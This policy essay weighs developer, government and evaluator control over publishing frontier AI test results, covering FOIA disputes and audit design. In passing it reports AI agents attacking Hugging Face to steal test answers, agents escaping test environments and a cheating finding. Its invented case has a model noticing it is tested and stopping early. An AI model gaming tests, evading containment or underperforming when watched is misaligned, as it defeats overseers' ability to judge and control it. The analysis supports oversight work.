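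The developer would argue that its model was the real source of the score. In *Smolen v. FAA* (2023), the Department of Justice's summary of another case about the aviation agency, the key question is who first supplied the information, not who wrote the document. The 737 MAX decision helps developers even more, because the court allowed the FAA to withhold comments that its own staff had written. The passengers' group wanted protection to stop once an agency had analysed or substantially reworked a company's data. Tatel rejected that limit and asked whether the comments would reveal what Boeing had supplied.

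Another precedent is *Lion Raisins Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2004), in which Judge Tashima upheld the government's refusal to release its inspectors' notes on the weight, colour and sugar content of raisins at competing plants. The Department of Justice cites the case as an example of an agency's own observations counting as information "obtained from a person". But the judge concentrated on competitive harm, because a rival could have used the notes to estimate how much each plant was selling.

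The hearing-aid reading seems stronger when only the score is published. Boeing had already given the FAA the technical data that the comments would have revealed, whereas a developer that lends a model does not supply the score, which exists only after the test is run. However, the precedent is an old trial court decision, and anyone with a laboratory could have bought the hearing aids and repeated the tests, which nobody outside the company can do with an unreleased model.

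The developer has a stronger claim over the material published with the score than over the score itself. If CAISI explained the result with extracts from the company's internal tests or details of how it trained the model, it would reveal information the company supplied. The developer's name might also qualify for withholding before release. In 2015 a court let the government withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme because disclosure could have affected their business. A court could therefore order CAISI to release the score of 62 but let it withhold the developer's name.

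### What the arguments support

Ownership gives a developer a good claim to control the documents, model versions and staff answers it provides. But an evaluator's view that a safety argument is weak is the evaluator's own work. OpenAI's contracts cover such views only because they define the tester's work as OpenAI's confidential information. A tester may agree to that definition in exchange for access, but owning the model does not in itself give OpenAI a claim to control the tester's views.

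The fear of revealing secrets likewise justifies removing the passage that contains the secret. Anthropic has kept the power to remove such passages from METR's reports but has given up any veto over METR's conclusions, so a developer can protect its secrets without controlling what an evaluator concludes.

The risk of error justifies showing the developer a draft and printing its reply if the two sides still disagree. METR made minor corrections to the four-company report after a week's notice, and none of the companies needed a veto to get them. A veto would also let a company block a correct report. This weakens the argument about markets for listed companies, because shareholders can lose money from a suppressed warning as well as a false one.

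Only the argument about access applies to the evaluator's conclusions. A promise to protect training methods will not reassure a company that fears a bad verdict, though it is uncertain whether such a company would withdraw. The VA predicted a similar response from hearing-aid makers, but Croake found that none had said it would submit fewer models if the agency published, and that the agency could have bought its samples for a five-figure sum. AI developers have more leverage than the hearing-aid makers did, because an agency cannot buy a model that is not yet for sale.

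Developers can reply that they have used their powers with restraint. METR has said that OpenAI's reviews did not change its conclusions, and Anthropic sometimes publishes sensitive results itself. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the company's August 2026 risk report gave an unreleased "Model 2" a score of 62.8 per cent on a test of its ability to replace Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Publishing these scores counts in Anthropic's favour, but it also makes it harder to argue that scores for unreleased models are always too sensitive to publish.

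Most of the evidence of restraint comes from reports that companies allowed to be published. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts makes the agreement's terms confidential, so an evaluator might need permission even to say that the company had blocked its report. Companies also don't always publish as much as they safely could. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic redacted an incident from the August report although its own model, Claude, had judged the incident important and publishable in some form. A model's opinion is weak evidence, but it suggests that Anthropic could have published a partial account.

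A better reply is that facts and conclusions can be hard to separate. If an evaluator reports that a model narrowly fails to automate AI research, competitors learn how close the developer is to that capability. In the 737 MAX case, a Boeing paralegal testified that even tables of contents would give readers a "roadmap" to the company's methods, and the court accepted that almost everything in the documents was confidential. Publishing conclusions without the developer's approval of the wording could therefore reveal a real secret.

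Evaluators can often deal with this by stating a conclusion more generally, but someone has to decide when it is general enough. Under FOIA, Boeing could object to a release, but the FAA made the decision. The FAA's specialists agreed with most of Boeing's objections. They disputed some, which Boeing withdrew, and the FAA then released that material. A court could review what the FAA withheld, with the burden of proof on the agency. OpenAI's published contract terms include no comparable check, so OpenAI rules on its own objections.

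## The view that the government should decide and may keep results secret

On this view, government officials should decide what the public learns from tests of frontier models, and may withhold results, mainly for national security. A developer that rules on its own objections to publication has a direct interest in the outcome. Officials don't own the model, and they can keep a finding secret even when the developer is willing to publish it. The United States has moved a long way towards this arrangement since June 2026. Officials have defended it mostly in short statements, so readers have to piece the full argument together from an executive order, a letter in a lawsuit and remarks to reporters.

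### Why a state might keep a score secret

President Trump stated the premise of this view in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He wrote that advanced AI strengthens the country but introduces "new national security considerations", and he made it policy to protect American technology from theft by adversaries.

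Published test results can help attackers. A report that a model can break into common industrial software gives a hostile intelligence service a reason to steal that model, or to buy access through a front company. If the report also describes the safeguard that failed, the service knows which weakness to try first. Even a report that a model failed a test helps an attacker by showing which defences still hold against current models.

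Officials may also know something that makes an innocent-looking result dangerous to publish. In the earlier example, a model completed 62 of CAISI's 100 hacking tasks. A nonprofit could check that a report on the test contained no working attack code, but it would not know if a hostile group had been stuck for a year on one of the 62 techniques. An intelligence agency might know this and realize that publishing a list of completed tasks would show the group which model to try.

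The case for secrecy is strongest in the weeks before a model's release. Trump's order provides for "trusted partners" to receive powerful models early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Defenders can then use a model to find and repair flaws before attackers have it, and publishing a result during that time could give attackers a head start. The government can also release a secret result later, but it cannot undo publication.

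The government can keep a result from the public and still protect potential victims. In the same order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate searching for software flaws and distributing patches. He also wanted security tools, including powerful models where appropriate, to reach rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The hospital in the opening example might therefore receive a patch for the flaw that the model can exploit, but it wouldn't learn that the model's safeguards fail when someone rewords a request.

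The claim that only the state can weigh these dangers is a good argument for keeping exact methods and pre-release results secret, but it is much less convincing for a general verdict on a model already on sale. Intelligence agencies may be the best judges of how a finding could help an attacker, but they have no special insight into how much hospitals, customers or other researchers would gain from it. They also collect foreign intelligence, so they may sometimes have a use for a weakness that a hospital would want fixed. After release, attackers can test the model themselves, so keeping its score secret protects much less.

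### From voluntary agreements to a classified benchmark

CAISI published more freely in its first years, as its joint reports with UK AISI show. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan.

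According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many had led to a public report. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from other agencies could take part. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments. Secret testing was therefore one option among several before the June order.

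In the order, Trump told the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and they had 60 days to do both. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

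The order is less clear about who decides what leaves the classified process. The departments are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read this to mean that the director decides when to share. But "such a determination" could just as easily refer to the decision about the threshold, in which case the order names nobody to decide on sharing. Either way, the order contains nothing about making results public.

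The same order provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (not 30 days before public release, as press accounts often say). The government's access is subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. A government that makes such promises in exchange for a model no longer decides on security grounds alone. It may keep a result secret because a developer asked it to, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that or security was the reason.

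A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo summarised the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

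The pause went further than the order required. Trump had classified the measurement of cyber capabilities, while the reported instruction covered CAISI's public reports on models generally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may partly reflect a dispute over who should do that work. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but this did not explain why CAISI should stop publishing.

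The halt did not apply to nonprofits. METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same month, under terms it had agreed with the company. Classification controls the government's own information, so an evaluator that has received none of it can still publish its own findings.

### A framework that only selected companies have seen

The government finished its voluntary framework around the start of August. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune on 4 August that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. Officials previewed it the same day to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. More than a month later, CBS News found it still unreleased.

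Some of the contents reached reporters anyway. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, collected the accounts in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). People briefed on the White House meetings described a 30-day review by officials from several parts of the administration. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, everyone who used it would be logged, and even the company's own staff would have limited access. The framework reportedly applied to closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, without clearly defining either condition.

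On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under FOIA for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority the government was using. It made matching requests about GOLD EAGLE, the name the government had given its cybersecurity clearinghouse in July. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

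In its memorandum, it argued that the order called for classifying only the benchmarking, and that the framework itself appeared to be unclassified. Officials had already shown the framework to private companies. An unnamed White House official had told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official was defending a general discretion to withhold information, without citing any particular danger.

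The science office soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the office had redacted nearly everything of substance. He could learn little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, records identifying the trusted partners, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. In a letter of 30 October, the cyber director's office said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any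 of them, even in part.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the government's index of the records. The index gives a reason for each refusal.

| Records withheld | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another law), 5 (internal deliberations and legal advice) |
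| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could use a model before release | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential commercial information) |

For Exemption 1, the government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". For Exemption 3, it relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It said it withheld the 28 messages partly because the partners' names came from developers' confidential customer lists. The government therefore made a commercial claim as well as a security claim for more than three-quarters of the pages.

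None of the 30 records appears to be a test result. The government can still argue that security requires keeping some of them secret. Trusted partners have a powerful model before the public does, so a list of their names would help anyone who wanted to steal the model. Withholding the seven-page framework is harder to justify on security grounds. It might describe how the government guards a model during review, but officials could remove that passage and publish the rest, including who conducts the review and what a developer must do.

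Exemption 1 also protects only information that the government has properly classified. In August, a White House official described the framework as unclassified, but in October the government claimed Exemption 1 for it. Officials may have classified it in the meantime, or the White House official may have been imprecise. A judge could ask for an explanation, though American courts usually defer to the government about harm to national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the claims by early November.

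The question of legal authority is also open. The only record the government identified on it was the draft order of 24 May, which it withheld as privileged. The published order disclaims any power to require a licence for new models, so outsiders have no official account of what happens when a developer declines to join the voluntary framework.

### Critics who accept some secrecy

Three weeks after the halt, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House in a letter his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. He also argued that CAISI's published work helped other researchers build on its findings and helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and he asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". That wording leaves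 the government free to withhold dangerous material, but Budd wanted it to publish by default and to need a reason for secrecy.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China's Communist Party, was more worried about CAISI itself. In his August letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he noted that the centre had lost one director after four days in April and another in July, and had no permanent replacement. He asked the secretary to explain by 1 September the specific justification for blocking its reports.

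Some critics fear that secrecy could hide an abuse of power. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy cited past retaliation against AI companies as a reason not to trust the government blindly. If test results are secret, the public can't tell whether the government restricted a model for honest reasons or to punish its owner.

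The evaluators' independence became a concern in the autumn. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps add to its budget of $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of the British institute's.

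This worry is about incentives, since the article contains no example of an altered finding. Secrecy makes it more serious because outsiders can't check a report that only officials read. If the centre published a softened account of a model, UK AISI or METR might have results that contradicted it, and other researchers could question the method. More money would help the centre run better tests but would not restore those checks.

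Government secrecy also hides less from adversaries than those who defend it on security grounds suggest. Foreign intelligence services can already read the system cards in which developers describe many of their own tests, and Anthropic has even published scores for an unreleased model. Keeping CAISI's results secret mainly deprives the public of an official check on what companies choose to disclose.

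Defenders of secrecy can answer that a government result may reveal more than a company's, because officials designed the test using classified knowledge of real attackers. That is a good reason to keep the tasks and detailed scores secret, but officials could still publish a short statement saying whether the government's results broadly agree with the developer's or show a more serious risk. Such a statement might occasionally reveal sensitive information, such as that a model has an ability nobody had suspected. Officials could then delay the statement and explain why to members of Congress in private.

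### Does secrecy follow hazard or nationality?

The halt was not complete. In July 2026, after the reported instruction to stop publishing, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna quoted their finding that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". The finding concerned cyber capabilities, the one subject Trump had placed in a classified process, and potential attackers could learn from it that a model they could download would attempt this work.

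Releasing this result would have been strange if officials had considered only the danger. A developer can repair the safeguards of a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

A model's nationality is an obvious alternative criterion. In the AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for propaganda and censorship and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Budd valued the centre's work partly because it publicly compared Chinese models with American ones. In October, Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and urged the government to work more closely with industry to counter China, according to Starks (2026) in *National cyber director*.

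But Kimi K3 also differed in other ways from most of the models in CAISI's agreements. CAISI could obtain it without Moonshot's permission, so it did not need to promise confidentiality. Because the model was already public, attackers could discover its weak safeguards themselves, and businesses considering it needed a warning. The administration's framework also exempted open-weight models, although officials told companies in August that they were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. CAISI also had a British partner that might have published even if CAISI did not.

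Khanna's main complaint, based on reports he cited, was that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Such findings would not help a hacker, and they concern the foreign rival that the administration is most eager to outdo. If the reports are right, officials are withholding some results for reasons that have little to do with hazard, and a simple preference for exposing Chinese models cannot explain the decision either.

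British practice suggests that the Americans had a choice. UK AISI, a government body, published a count of unsanctioned actions by AI agents and named two leading American models in it. Those results were unwelcome, though they may have been less sensitive than a measure of hacking skill.

An American open-weight model with weak safeguards would better show whether the centre published its Kimi K3 report because the model is open or because it is Chinese, since the two models would differ only in origin. If the centre published a comparable warning about the American model, openness would be enough to explain the Kimi K3 report. If it tested the American model and published nothing, nationality would be the more likely explanation. American buyers would then be reading official warnings about Chinese products without knowing whether domestic ones had failed the same tests.

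## The view that evaluators should publish by default

An evaluator that publishes by default releases its findings unless it has a specific reason to withhold something, and embarrassment to the developer does not count as a reason. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, works this way. It shows developers a draft so they can point out confidential business information, but under its rules they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". Those rules build on AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum.

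Some government testers take a similar view. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, members of the AAIMES Network, an international group of public testing bodies, recommend maximum transparency by default, except for material that could cause harm or spoil a test.

### The people who bear the risk

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, insurers, investors and policymakers live with the effects of frontier models but can do little to examine or contest them. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the OpenAI agents that attacked it took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, trying to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were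 responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. One of the models was an unreleased prototype, which outsiders could not inspect.

Publication might not have prevented the attack. Two months earlier, METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, including some in which agents escaped from test environments. Readers of that report could learn that such escapes happened, but not who was in danger. People at risk need findings specific enough to act on, but the most specific findings are often the most useful to attackers, which is a problem for advocates of publication.

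The argument for publishing is stronger when the evaluator is a government body, because taxpayers have already paid for the results. British taxpayers fund UK AISI, and American taxpayers fund CAISI. Judge Croake gave weight to public expense when he ordered the release of the hearing-aid scores. But taxpayers also pay for intelligence work that properly stays secret. Public funding is therefore a better argument against a developer's veto than against secrecy on real security grounds, and it does not apply to a nonprofit funded by donations.

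METR's proposals would make developers partly responsible for informing the public. *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (2025) sets out the information METR considered relevant to making those risks visible. A separate METR proposal is about giving the public better information on loss of control, the risk that AI systems will escape human control.

According to The Decoder, METR proposed in July 2026 that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks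 or months, so METR suggested that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner.

METR and Redwood Research soon investigated the Hugging Face attack itself, but on more limited terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* complained that the investigators could examine only the period from 7 to 13 July and answer only seven set questions. A right to publish is much less useful if the developer also chooses which questions the evaluators can answer.

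### How a veto distorts the published record

Suppose evaluators test ten models and write one report on each. They find a serious problem in three of the models, and developers veto two of those three reports. Readers of the eight published reports would conclude that one model in eight has a serious problem, when the true figure is three in ten.

Readers could correct for the veto if they knew how often developers used it. For example, if developers block two of every three unfavourable reports, each one published represents three that were written, so a published ratio of favourable to unfavourable reports of 7:1 becomes 7:3 after correction. In practice, nobody outside the companies knows the blocking rate, and the corrected ratio depends heavily on it.

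| Share of unfavourable reports blocked | Unfavourable reports implied | Estimated share of all evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 8 (12.5%) |
| Half | 2 | 2 in 9 (22%) |
| Two-thirds | 3 | 3 in 10 (30%) |
| Nine-tenths | 10 | 10 in 17 (59%) |

These figures are rough because they rest on a single unfavourable report. Even so, the same eight reports could come from an industry where a few models are troubling or from one where most are.

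If each model is evaluated only once, and the developer can block the report but not change it, a favourable report is as informative about that model as it would be without a veto. The veto does make favourable reports weaker evidence about the industry, because unfavourable reports on other models may have been blocked. It also gives readers reason to be more suspicious of any model that has no report.

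An individual report does lose value when a developer can take a test more than once. If a test gives the right verdict four times in five, a favourable result is four times as likely for a safe model (80 per cent) as for a dangerous one (20 per cent). A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should be 80 per cent confident that the model is safe after one favourable result.

The developer could instead commission three independent evaluations and publish one favourable report if it gets any. A safe model will produce at least one favourable report about 99 per cent of the time, and a dangerous model about 49 per cent of the time. A published favourable report is then only about twice as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, so the reader should be about 67 per cent confident that the model is safe. The text of the report could be identical in both cases.

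A veto can also affect reports that nobody blocks, because evaluators may soften their wording to get approval. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether someone has softened or withheld negative findings.

### Announcing every evaluation

A duty to announce every evaluation reduces this damage, even if the developer keeps its veto. In the example, readers would know that evaluators had tested ten models and two reports were missing. If reports were missing only because of vetoes, readers could work out that three of the ten were unfavourable. If some were missing for innocent reasons, such as an abandoned test, the number would be between one and three. Readers would also know which two models to ask about, and a developer with a good report would have a reason to release it to avoid suspicion.

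Charnock and colleagues discuss a contract clause of this kind, under which the developer can block the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the engagement. They point out that the public would then never see adverse findings, and might mistake a company's participation for a sign that its practices are adequate. The hospital in the opening example would learn only that an evaluation had taken place.

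The announcement also has to be binding before anyone knows the result. Otherwise, a company could still withdraw without public notice, as the terms of METR's four-company report allowed. If the model's existence is still secret, the evaluator could give the sealed announcement to a third party, which would open it on release day.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should issue findings whether or not they are favourable. Every evaluation would produce a public statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a verdict, so a company could not avoid a bad result by withholding information. If ten evaluations each produced such a statement, readers would know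 what proportion were favourable without guessing how often publication was blocked.

Neither duty helps with evaluations that never take place. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good news. They recommend continuous assessment inside the company, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. This would stop companies from choosing when outsiders assess them. Unpublished drug trials have caused a similar problem in medicine.

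### What would stay secret, and for how long

Advocates of default publication would still withhold a lot. The AAIMES Network's list of what to withhold includes dangerous content in test sets, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that developers could use for training. An evaluator can publish a substitute for much of this, such as an account of how it created and checked the questions, with a few invented examples. It can send a working attack to the developer and to government institutes while telling the public only that the attack exists. The network's members have not agreed on what to share, and UK AISI described one of their meetings at which the question remained open.

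These proposals mostly give principles rather than dates, and the right period depends on the material. Time alone does not make hazardous detail safe to publish, because instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous after the model that produced them is retired. SecureBio decides what is hazardous by using a standard set of biological requests that models should refuse, by consulting academics, civil society and governments, or by doing both, so the developer does not decide alone.

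Details of a vulnerability are much less sensitive once the developer has fixed it. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that METR had found in its monitoring of AI agents, according to Charnock and colleagues. Other faults may take months to fix or have no complete remedy. The evaluator needs a deadline, because a developer could otherwise keep a finding secret by leaving the fault unfixed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators recommend a period for repairs and then check the result. If the period ends without a repair, the evaluator can publish that the fault exists and how serious it is, while still withholding how to exploit it.

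Evaluators need to keep test questions secret, from developers as well as the public, for as long as they use the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that, without such protection, an evaluator's independence or results are hard to trust. SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and compares each model's performance on those tasks with its performance on the rest. It also reports only summary statistics, so that developers cannot identify individual tasks and train for them. Once an evaluator retires a test, it can release the questions and let others check the old scores.

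Developers could still protect commercial secrets through a narrow right of redaction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting them remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore give the full report to an oversight body as well as the company, and Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted versions to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Somebody besides the developer's own staff could then see what the public version left out.

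### Mistakes, headlines and the rewards of alarm

Evaluators will sometimes publish mistakes. Advocates accept that the developer should see a draft and have a limited time to identify factual errors, while the evaluator keeps control of the text. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that a panel of other evaluators examine technical disputes, and that evaluators retest after the developer has made corrections. Anything still unresolved would stay in the full assessment record, which goes to the company and the oversight body but not to the public. SecureBio publishes errata when it discovers an error or changes its mind.

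A developer reviewing a report also has good reason to challenge it for wrongly calling its model dangerous, but much less reason to challenge it for wrongly calling the model safe. Independent researchers can catch the second kind of mistake only if the evaluator publishes enough of its method, and many evaluators do not. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access to the model. A policy of publishing by default would have to include this information for outside researchers to catch these mistakes.

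Headlines are harder to control. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol contained a striking finding about cheating and a mild overall verdict, and a newspaper could easily have printed only the finding. In August 2025, METR published notes on the trade-offs in communicating surprising or nuanced findings.

Confidence intervals can help a little. The AAIMES Network recommends publishing one with almost every score, to show the range to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions. In the earlier example, a model completed 62 of CAISI's 100 hacking tasks. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 52 to 71, so a rival's score of 66 would not show that the rival was more dangerous. A careless reporter may ignore the interval, but other readers can use it to correct the story. SecureBio also releases its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate,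 so that readers have more than a few sentences in a system card.

A more serious objection concerns motives, because an evaluator that publishes an alarming result may gain attention, influence and donations. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and some people who fund work on AI risk may prefer evaluators that find risks. This does not show that METR exaggerates, and it has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from current models is low. But bias can also affect which dangers an evaluator chooses to look for.

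Evaluators also face pressure in the other direction, because they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money or future jobs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The two pressures will not reliably cancel out, and most proposals for auditor independence address only the dependence on developers. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. Charnock and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which is a developer's promise not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope.

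Kalkar and colleagues come closer to answering the worry about alarm. They argue that neither financial interests nor ideological commitments should determine the findings, and they propose testing evaluators as forensic laboratories test their own analysts. Some of these tests could be hidden in an evaluator's ordinary work. The organisers would see the error if an evaluator reported a serious danger in a model they knew to be harmless.

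Supporters of publishing by default also want reports to separate the results of planned tests from anything the evaluator found while exploring. An evaluator that runs ten tests and publicises only the three alarming results distorts the record as badly as a developer that blocks those three. Publishing by default should therefore oblige evaluators to release reassuring results too, including those from tests they had expected to make news.

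## Six findings and what each view would release

An invented case makes the three views easier to compare. The institute, company, model and numbers are all made up, but most of the findings resemble something a real evaluator has reported.

An American government institute has spent two weeks testing the unreleased model from the hospital example. The company has already announced the model and plans to release it in ten days, so its existence is no secret. Under the access agreement, the institute received a version with the safeguards removed, the model's raw reasoning and a private copy of the company's risk report. The company expects to have a partial repair ready by release day and a full one in six weeks. The institute has six findings:

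1. **A capability score.** The model completed 62 of 100 hacking tasks. The company's previous model completed 41.
2. **A judgement on the company's risk claim.** In its report, the company claims that the model would add little to what ordinary criminals can already do. It bases this on 40 plainly worded requests, all of which the model refused, and a survey of 15 of its own engineers. The institute considers the claim poorly supported.
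3. **An excerpt of the model's reasoning.** In nine of the 38 tasks it failed, the model wrote that it was probably being tested and should stop before the last step. The institute wants to print six lines from one of them.
4. **A general statement that a safeguard failed.** The safeguard against helping with network attacks did not hold up in testing.
5. **The exact method that defeated it.** This is a form of words that anyone could copy and paste.
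6. **An internal figure.** In the private report, the company estimates that AI makes its research 1.8 times as fast.

The table shows what a consistent supporter of each view would probably do with each finding. Real companies, officials and evaluators sometimes act differently.

| Finding | The developer approves | The government decides | The evaluator publishes by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 62 | Delay until release, then publish if the company agrees | Withhold, perhaps with a brief statement after release | Publish now, with the method and margin of error |
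| Judgement on the risk claim | Publish only if the company agrees | Tell officials now and decide about the public later | Publish now, with the company's reply |
| Reasoning excerpt | Withhold or shorten | Withhold | Publish now, without any hacking detail |
| General statement that a safeguard failed | Delay until the full repair | Warn selected defenders and delay the public statement | Publish now |
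| Exact method | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold at least until the full repair |
| Speed-up of 1.8 | Withhold | Withhold from the public | Publish the figure and withhold the data behind it |

If a nonprofit had run the same tests, its contract with the company would matter more than classification.

### The method and the fact that it worked

Under all three views, evaluators would keep the exact method private until the company has fixed the fault. The wording would be immediately useful to an attacker but almost useless to a hospital, because only the company can change the model. Canada's AI safety institute calls this approach "selective disclosure", according to AISI.

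Keeping the method secret also keeps the test useful, even after the repair. If the company trains the model to refuse one sentence, later testers who try that sentence will learn little about whether a slightly different one would work. The institute in the invented case should therefore test the repair with new wordings. It should also check whether the original wording works on other companies' models before anyone publishes it. A supporter of default publication would release the method after these checks, but a developer or a security official might never release it.

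The views differ more over the general statement that a safeguard failed. Before release, only the company and its testers can use the model, so an attacker who reads the statement can't yet exploit the failure. The statement becomes more dangerous on release day, when the fault is only partly repaired and attackers have a reason to look for it. Publishing before then gives the company time to postpone the release. But people will remember the statement, so early publication may help attackers if the company releases the model on schedule anyway.

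How much a finding reveals also depends on its wording. An evaluator can warn customers that "a safeguard failed in testing" without telling an attacker much. Adding that it failed "when we reworded the request" gives both groups more information and considerably narrows the attacker's search.

### The score before release

The developer objects to publishing the score now for commercial reasons, since rivals might infer from the jump from 41 to 62 that a new training method has worked. Even evaluators that favour openness, such as METR, currently keep such numbers secret, but they do so partly to protect their access. Their practice therefore does not show that every such score is harmful to publish.

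A security official would object that a hostile group could use the score to choose which model to steal. Supporters of publication would reply that a bad score could change the company's plans, or a hospital's decision to buy, only in the ten days before release.

The score is also uncertain because the model stopped early in nine tasks. It is 62 per cent if those tasks count as failures, 68 per cent (62 of 91) if they are left out, and 71 per cent if they count as successes. The institute can publish all three figures, but readers need to know why the model stopped to choose between them, and the reasoning excerpt is the best evidence of that. If the institute only paraphrased the excerpt, readers could not judge whether the model had held back or had written an excuse for a task it could not do.

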